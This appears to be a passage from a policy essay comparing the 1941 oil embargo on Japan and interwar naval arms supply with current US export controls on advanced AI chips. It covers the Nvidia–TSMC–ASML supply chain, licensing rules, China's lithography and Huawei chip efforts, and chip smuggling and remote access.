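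Morton's account supplies much of the case that Japan was already heading for conflict and that the embargo only brought it forward. The army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics in December 1940. By January 1941 officials were printing money for use in occupied southern territories, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the southward advance and resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and America.

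These preparations are not conclusive, because armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. In July 1941 the leadership was still divided. Nagano wanted Japan to drop its alliance with Germany and Italy, and the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, spent the next three months looking for a settlement. In their September memorandum, the chiefs also gave reasons for urgency besides oil, including American rearmament, the weather, and the need to finish in the south by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked.

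The embargo did give the United States something to bargain with. In November Japan drew up an offer to advance no further in southeast Asia, and possibly to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina, in return for oil and an end to the freeze. Washington wanted much more, including a withdrawal from China, and Japanese army leaders refused. A smaller demand might at least have delayed war, though it would have meant selling fuel to an army still fighting in China.

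The best reading is probably that Japan's expansion made war likely and the embargo did much to determine its date and scale. Without the embargo, Japan could have waited to see whether Germany defeated the Soviet Union, and might have stayed out of the war when Germany failed. Once its stocks began to fall, it could no longer wait. Military planners in Washington had objected to the freeze because it might drive Japan to war for oil. Others disagreed, including Sherman Miles, the army's acting intelligence chief, who argued that supplies sent to Japan were "worse than wasted".

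### What a buyer does while its stocks last

Oil stocks delayed the effect of the embargo on Japan and would have delayed the effect of one on Italy. Italy's stocks could have outlasted its war, so an embargo might have damaged its economy without saving Ethiopia. Japan's stocks gave it a year and a half. It could not develop a substitute in that time, but it could conquer the Dutch oilfields, which were within reach of its fleet, while the fleet still had fuel. An embargo that caused shortages at once would have left Japan less able to attack, but no supplier could impose one after selling it oil for years.

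Oil stocks also create a deadline, because they shrink with use. A country that can see when it will run out may prefer a bad gamble now to certain weakness later. Lathes and AI chips keep working after a supplier refuses to sell more, so a country cut off from them is under less pressure. It falls behind gradually and has no fixed date by which to act, though it may still act early if it expects the gap to become decisive.

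Japan's decision does not show that embargoes normally lead to war. Japan had a powerful navy and a nearby source of oil to seize, and it faced an American demand that its army considered intolerable. If any one of these conditions had been absent, its leaders might have chosen differently. Seizing the oil also did not solve their problem for long. The planners had assumed that new shipbuilding could replace the ships lost at sea, but by the end of the second year of the war sinkings exceeded construction, and oil in Sumatra was of little use without tankers to carry it home.

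## Who controls the supply of advanced AI chips?

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors, owns no chip factory. TSMC makes the silicon in Taiwan, using Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and joins it to memory that usually comes from South Korea. A government that wants to keep AI processors from a rival can try to intervene at any of these steps. Its chances of success depend on how many firms can do the work and, even more, on how many governments have power over them.

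Nvidia's B200 processor is a good example to follow through production. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, which some US lawmakers want to keep out of China by law.

### Designing the processor

The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two large pieces of silicon. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the Blackwell generation cost about $10 billion to develop.

Advanced chips have too many transistors for anyone to place by hand. Engineers describe what each circuit should do, and design software turns the description into a layout and checks it for errors. A mistake that may take hours to correct on a screen takes months to correct in finished silicon. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of this software. The first two are American, and the third is German-owned but has its headquarters in Oregon. In May 2025 the US government told all three that they needed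 licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

A buyer to whom Nvidia refused to sell AI chips could buy from AMD, or rent chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. But all four companies are American, so one government can stop all of them from selling. The main designer outside the United States is Huawei of China. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, reports that Huawei will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which together have less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

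### How an EUV machine works

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC as a set of files. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The process takes hundreds of steps and about three months.

TSMC prints the finest layers with EUV lithography:

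1. The machine fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 a second. Each is thinner than a human hair.
2. A laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a hot plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre).
3. A curved mirror gathers the light. Air and glass would both absorb it, so the machine keeps the light in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.
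4. Further mirrors direct the light onto a mask, which is itself a mirror and carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The machine moves the mask and the wafer together to expose one strip after another, and must line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres.
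6. A chemical bath then removes part of the coating, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film underneath.

The mirrors are among the hardest parts to make. Each has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each layer a few nanometres thick, and still reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After eleven reflections, roughly the number in a standard machine, about 2 percent of the light remains (0.7<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.02). The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and one machine can draw more than a megawatt of electricity.

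A short formula shows why chipmakers put up with all this:

R = k × λ ÷ NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next in a tightly packed pattern, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. k depends on how well the chipmaker tunes the process, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV, the older deep ultraviolet method, uses light of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35, so the smallest R it can reach in one exposure is about 36 nanometres. For a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres.

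A chipmaker without EUV can get past the 36-nanometre limit by splitting one layer into several exposures, but this takes longer and each extra step adds a risk of spoiling the wafer. Process names are a poor guide to these distances. TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a "4-nanometre" process, but that name is a marketing label and does not measure any particular part of the chip.

### Why only ASML sells one

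American national laboratories and a group of chipmakers led by Intel paid for much of the early research on EUV in the 1990s. ASML joined that effort, while its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, worked separately. In 2012 ASML's largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to invest in the company to speed up the work. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that was developing the light source. Chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume only around 2019, and by then Nikon and Canon had given up on the technology.

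A second maker of EUV machines would struggle to recover its investment. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, or almost €190 million each, and five chipmakers buy nearly all of them. A competitor would have to spend many years and billions of dollars to win part of that business from a supplier the customers already trust.

In the 1920s Britain subsidised its armour makers during a similar shortage of buyers. Japan's government supported EUV research in the 2000s but did not keep Nikon and Canon in the market after they fell behind, and only one supplier remained.

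ASML in turn depends on suppliers it could not easily replace. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Cymer still builds light sources in San Diego, which helps give the US government a legal claim over machines that a Dutch company assembles.

### Fabrication, memory and packaging

In addition to ASML's machines, TSMC needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. These come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

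Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips with EUV machines. Nvidia could move a design to one of them, but its engineers would have to adapt the layout to a different manufacturing process, which usually takes a year or more. Neither company has enough spare capacity to take over all of TSMC's AI work.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. A B200 has eight stacks of it, each a pile of thin memory chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them. Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel and allows more of it to move at once. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all make these stacks, but Nvidia only uses stacks that pass its tests, and Samsung spent much of 2024 and 2025 trying to get what was then its newest type through them.

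In the last main step, packaging, TSMC mounts the two pieces of silicon and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, then attaches the assembly to a larger board. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States can do some of this work. Ajinomoto of Japan supplies almost all of the insulating film used in the board.

Most steps in the supply chain have at least two or three capable firms, but EUV machines come from a single supplier, and Ajinomoto is nearly the only source of its type of film. The shares below are approximate and date from 2025 or early 2026.

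| Step | Main firms | Market share | Alternatives to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate | Several, nearly all American |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) | The three together: about 75% | Two |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
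| Most advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC: about 90% | Two, after a redesign |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK Hynix: a little over half; the others about a fifth each | Two |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor, Intel (US) | TSMC: a large majority | Two or three, for some designs |

Alternative suppliers help less when all of them are busy. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers have all struggled to keep up with AI demand. A country that lost one memory supplier would have to wait behind earlier customers at the other two. The Soviet naval mission had the same difficulty with American shipyards in 1939.

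### How a state can use a central position

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why concentration of this kind gives some governments power over others. Economic networks tend to develop a few hubs that most traffic passes through. A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic to learn what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

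One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, after strong American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

In their account, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners cooperate. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, a 2025 law review article, Bradford, Li and Waxman expect the United States to keep favouring export controls on chips because the executive can impose them largely by itself, whereas big subsidy programmes are harder to sustain. The European Union has "great leverage" through ASML, but it relies largely on national governments to use it. The Dutch government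 therefore decides whether to license an ASML machine, and Washington can put pressure on one small country more easily than on the EU as a whole.

Both of Farrell and Newman's effects appear in the chip trade. TSMC sees the designs of every customer whose chips it makes, so a rule requiring it to check its customers gives American officials information they could hardly get elsewhere. The same rule can then stop TSMC from serving some customers.

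The comparison between SWIFT and ASML is imperfect. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, so a competing network is worth little until many have joined it. A country that managed to build its own EUV machine, which only ASML can now make, could use it at once without persuading anyone else to switch. Chip chokepoints are therefore probably harder to get around than financial ones at first, but they may disappear faster once somebody does.

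The naval arms industry had no comparable hub, so Britain could neither watch the work at Kure nor interrupt it.

### Licences, American technology and spare parts

Export licensing is the simplest of the legal tools. A government lists the goods that need permission to leave the country, and officials can then refuse a sale, delay it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licenses. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China.

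Ordinary licensing would not let the United States control a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. For that it relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. In the case of an AI chip, it works like this:

1. A Chinese company designs a powerful processor and asks TSMC to make it.
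2. TSMC's factory contains American machines, so the finished chip falls under American rules even if no American firm has touched it.
3. TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip to China.
4. If TSMC delivers it anyway, the US government can fine the company or cut it off from American machines, parts and software.

The threat in the last step makes the claim effective abroad. In May 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's biggest customers. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments to the company that September. The American restrictions of October 2022 used the same approach for AI chips in general and, as Bradford and colleagues describe, covered American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world. Britain made no such claim over Japanese armour, although Kure had learned to make some of it under licence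 from Vickers.

A separate test covers foreign products that contain American parts. American rules normally apply to these products only if the controlled American content exceeds a minimum share of their value, often 25 percent. For some goods the United States has removed the minimum, so a single American component can bring a product under the rules.

Servicing is the third tool, and it can affect machines that a country already owns. A lithography machine needs replacement parts, software updates and frequent adjustment by specialists. The 2022 restrictions barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and American toolmakers quickly withdrew staff from some of them. Japan could use the German lathe for *Yamato*'s guns without its maker's help, but an ASML machine's output would probably fall over months or years if ASML stopped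 maintaining it. The owner might slow the decline by stockpiling parts, taking them from other machines or training its own technicians.

### What the United States allowed China to buy in December 2026

The US government does not allow China to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, including Blackwell. It allows China to buy some chips from the previous generation, under conditions it has changed several times.

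American rules grade AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. The H200 meets both limits, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP just under 21,000.

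President Donald Trump had announced the change the month before, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), one condition is that enough chips remain available for American buyers.

China also restricts these sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each Chinese company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or whether the halt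 was permanent. The licences did not oblige Nvidia to sell, so they did not guarantee supply.

Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train language models in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

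The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across a linked group. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the requirement begins far below the scale that matters most for AI restraint. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also removes the minimum share of American content, so an operator cannot avoid it by putting the chips into a foreign-made server.

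The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. The exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

Three other parts of the rule affect the supply chain:

- Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the sellers report the shipments.
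- Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are restricted AI chips. The rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.
- The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips across most of the world. The government had never enforced it. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

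The restrictions on chipmaking equipment are less complete. China cannot buy EUV machines, and the Netherlands requires licences for immersion DUV machines, but ASML still does a large business in China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. It would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

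Congress had not passed any of these changes by early December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already blocks those sales, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing them. Four days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the new limits on equipment might be delayed until 2027.

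### Battleships and AI chips side by side

A refusal to sell advanced chips would not affect most existing weapons. Bradford and colleagues point out that the newest American stealth fighter still uses a type of chip from about twenty years ago. China's armed forces want advanced chips for AI, but they could operate their ships and aircraft without them, so a chip embargo would be less likely to create the kind of deadline that the oil embargo created for Japan.

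In the table below, the rival is Japan in 1935 for the naval goods and China in 2026 for the chips. The replacement times for chips are rough estimates and assume China gets no outside help.

| | Number of makers | Does the rival have its own? | Time to replace foreign supply | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | About a dozen works in the five treaty powers | Yes, at Kure | None needed; a newcomer might have taken a decade | Any seller, but with no effect on Japan |
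| Heavy guns | About ten works | Yes, at Kure and Muroran | None needed; the Soviet Union took four or five years to test a 16-inch gun | Any seller, but with no effect on Japan |
| Hulls | About 18 yards | Yes, in four yards | None needed; merchant yards gave a newcomer a start | Any seller, but with no effect on Japan |
| EUV lithography | One | None in commercial use | Perhaps a decade or more from the start of serious work | The Netherlands; the United States through American parts and technology |
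| Most advanced fabrication | Three | Partly, with older machines and more waste | Several years, even with the right machines | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; the United States also through its tools |
| AI processor design | About half a dozen large firms | Yes, but its chips are weaker | A few years for a competitive chip, possibly longer for its software | The United States, for nearly all the leading designs |

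## Can China build its own chip industry as the naval powers built theirs?

Japan ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers in 1910, and by 1921 its navy had a bigger gun of its own design in service. At the same pace, counting from the American restrictions of October 2022, China would replace its foreign chipmaking suppliers by about 2033. Some forecasters expect roughly that date, but most of the evidence points to a later one, because chipmaking is much harder to copy than armour or guns were.

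### Why battleship making spread

An armour works could survive without being competitive, because its own government would pay extra to avoid depending on foreigners and the plate only had to be good enough.

The leading firms also sold their methods. In the 1890s Krupp of Germany licensed its process for face-hardened armour to steelmakers in Britain, France and the United States. In 1907 Armstrong and Vickers became part-owners of the new steelworks at Muroran, which later made heavy guns for the Japanese navy. Britain and Japan were then allies, so the British government had little reason to interfere. A newcomer with a licence then needed fairly few kinds of heavy equipment, mainly furnaces, presses and long lathes. These were expensive, but several countries sold them and they stayed useful for decades.

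Chipmakers compete in a world market, where a factory with an inferior lithography machine gets fewer good chips from each wafer and loses customers. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a Chinese-made lithography machine in its factory. The standard also rises faster than it did for naval guns. A heavy gun from 1921 was still a first-class weapon in 1941, whereas TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. China's best factories are still refining their 7-nanometre process.

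The list of suppliers is also far longer. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. A latecomer has to bring thousands of specialised products up to standard at about the same time, because one poor component can spoil the whole machine. Even the light-sensitive coating is a problem. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the type that immersion DUV uses.

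China's government is now trying to do what admiralties did, paying for machines that no commercial buyer would choose. Its main chip investment fund aims to invest $48 billion in its third phase, and lithography is an explicit target. The money makes up for the shortage of customers, but suppliers still have to learn how to make the parts.

### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that copying the most advanced weapons has become much harder since the age of the dreadnought. It disputes a common view among international relations scholars that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it. Britain completed *Dreadnought*, the first modern all-big-gun battleship, in December 1906, and Germany completed its own version less than three years later. China, by contrast,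 was still struggling to match American fighters.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. A weapon with more parts can fail in more ways, and its makers have to eliminate even very rare faults. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Engineers learn to remove such faults mostly through experience, and much of what they learn is never written down. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and colleagues, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

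China's EUV project fits this argument well. People involved in it said that its prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. But the project also shows that a company can get around the problem by hiring people who already have the experience. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, did this when it recruited a team of engineers along with Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

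Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the article in the journal that had published it. The naval record suggests one objection. Germany may have found copying easy because it was already a leading industrial power in 1906, with Krupp's armour the model for everyone else's. The Soviet Union, by contrast, failed to copy its Swiss turbines. The question is then whether today's China is more like Germany or the Soviet Union.

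The fighter example is also out of date, since by the mid-2020s China had built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters and begun to fit them with Chinese engines. A rival may not need to match the best technology exactly. Slightly worse armour still stopped shells, and several weaker chips can do the work of one better chip if there is enough electricity to run them. Gilli and Gilli make a strong case that catching up takes a long time, but a weaker case that a rich and determined country cannot do it.

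### A prototype, a working machine and volume production

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs often treat three different achievements as one. A prototype shows that the physics works. A working machine can print usable chips. Volume production requires many machines that print them quickly for months with few failures. *China's Lithography Leap*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, sets the threshold for high-volume manufacturing at 140 wafers an hour for immersion DUV and 90 for EUV. ASML had EUV machines that could count as pre-commercial in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

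| Equipment | China's position in late 2026 | Main things still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machine | Early production: about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | Further testing, speed, precise alignment, reliability |
| EUV machine | A prototype that has made no chips | Usable chips, then everything needed for volume production |
| EUV light source | A separate 15-watt prototype | Much more power and long-term stability |

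China is furthest along with immersion DUV. Its home-grown machines are made by Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from the country's main lithography firms, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, so 25 home-grown ones by the end of 2027 would be a modest addition even if they all worked well.

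The source who identified Aishengna said its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A prototype from one of the teams it absorbed was reportedly suitable for 28-nanometre chips, well short of the 7-nanometre ones that China's best factories make with imported machines. But a chip has many coarser layers, and a domestic machine that printed those could free an ASML machine for the finest ones. Aishengna could therefore help China increase its output of advanced chips before the country can build a machine that prints their finest layers.

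The EUV prototype is much further from use. Its builders reportedly took some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, so the prototype does not show that Chinese suppliers can make those parts. The official target for producing working chips is 2028, but some people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source with a claimed 90 percent of its components made in China. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source was three to five years from mass production. ASML's first volume-production machines used about 250 watts, so a 15-watt source would take roughly 17 times as long to deliver the energy needed to expose the coating on a wafer. A finished machine would also need mirrors, a wafer stage and many other parts.

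Some of the publicity has political motives. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed Korean specialists who suspected that China wanted to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions, and that state-backed researchers needed results to attract more funding. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that an earlier Chinese lithography machine had caused a stir, but had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that state money often goes to duplicate or unworkable projects. Even so, the government can afford to fund many projects that fail, and may need only one to succeed.

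### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

China can make AI chips without EUV, though in small numbers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Their figures come from a longer study by Epoch AI, which measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million. Bresnick's figure of less than 1 percent counted only Huawei's newest chips and compared them with the output of all its American competitors.

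Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out which memory could fit each type of Ascend chip and how much of it Huawei could get.

| Ascend chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
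| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

By these uncertain estimates, a third of the chips use foreign memory and only about a sixth use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls on them took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. TSMC also made many of the 910C's processors. Huawei's current output therefore overstates what China could produce by itself.

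If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, but its lead in computing per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its chips improve, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

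Huawei's other difficulty is making large chips on an old process. A rough formula gives the share of chips that come out without a defect:

Y = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres are good. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would be good. Huawei's 910C uses two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 950 uses two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, that change would raise the share of good pieces from about 18 percent to 35 percent.

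Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, to fit in more transistors without finer lithography. Both layers have to work, so stacking reduces the share of usable chips. With 800-square-millimetre pieces at the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of stacks would have two good layers, before counting any damage from joining them. Much of the equipment for joining the layers is outside American export controls, which is probably one reason Huawei chose this route.

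Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Its next system will link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Performance then depends on software that keeps distant chips from waiting for one another, and Huawei's is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

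Huawei is not yet much of an alternative supplier for other countries either. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. The Ottomans could turn to Germany when Britain kept their battleships, but a country that loses access to Nvidia today would have trouble getting many chips from China.

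### The Horinger data centre

Outsiders can check some of this with satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much computing equipment, each building could handle. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four suitable buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that three of the four were running.

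The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's past sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 percent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to the size of Colossus 2, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

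China has plenty of electricity and can put up buildings quickly, so the shortage of good chips is probably the main cause of the difference. But Horinger has more than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train an advanced model, so the controls limit how large Chinese training runs can be and how many can run at once, but do not prevent them.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and legal sales

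Chinese companies also use many American chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is over five times the capacity of the four buildings at Horinger. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to a million chips, which might provide as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

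Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese-made servers, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China, so most of these servers must pass through other countries. Those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The customs category includes legal servers, and licensed H200s could account for some of the money, so the data are better evidence of large-scale smuggling than of its exact size.

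Smugglers can supply parts as well as finished chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Memory is harder to smuggle in the quantities Huawei would need. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

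Renting remote access to chips is simpler, and until recently it was mostly legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that American officials were mapping the practice after a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to it. The November rule on remote access followed. On 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted seven firms in southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials had been investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

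A supplier keeps more control over a chip it rents out than over one that is smuggled. The supplier, or a government with power over it, can end the rental at any time, while a smuggled chip may run for years. Some rental could therefore preserve the power to deny access, as long as the supplier knows who the customer is and is prepared to cut them off.

Licensed sales could be larger than any of these leaks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year. Actual sales have been far smaller.

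### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the further restrictions in the MATCH Act would backfire by hastening China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year. The *Global Times*, the Chinese state newspaper that published Zhang's article, has an interest in it too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a similar case for selling chips to China.

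Those who expect the controls to speed up China's toolmaking could still be right. Toolmakers improve their machines by watching chipmakers use them, and Chinese chipmakers had little reason to put up with bad domestic machines while they could buy good Dutch ones. Chinese toolmakers' sales of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment have jumped since the controls began. SMIC, which can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML, has reportedly tested a Chinese one. Liu (2026) likewise reported in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States stepped in.

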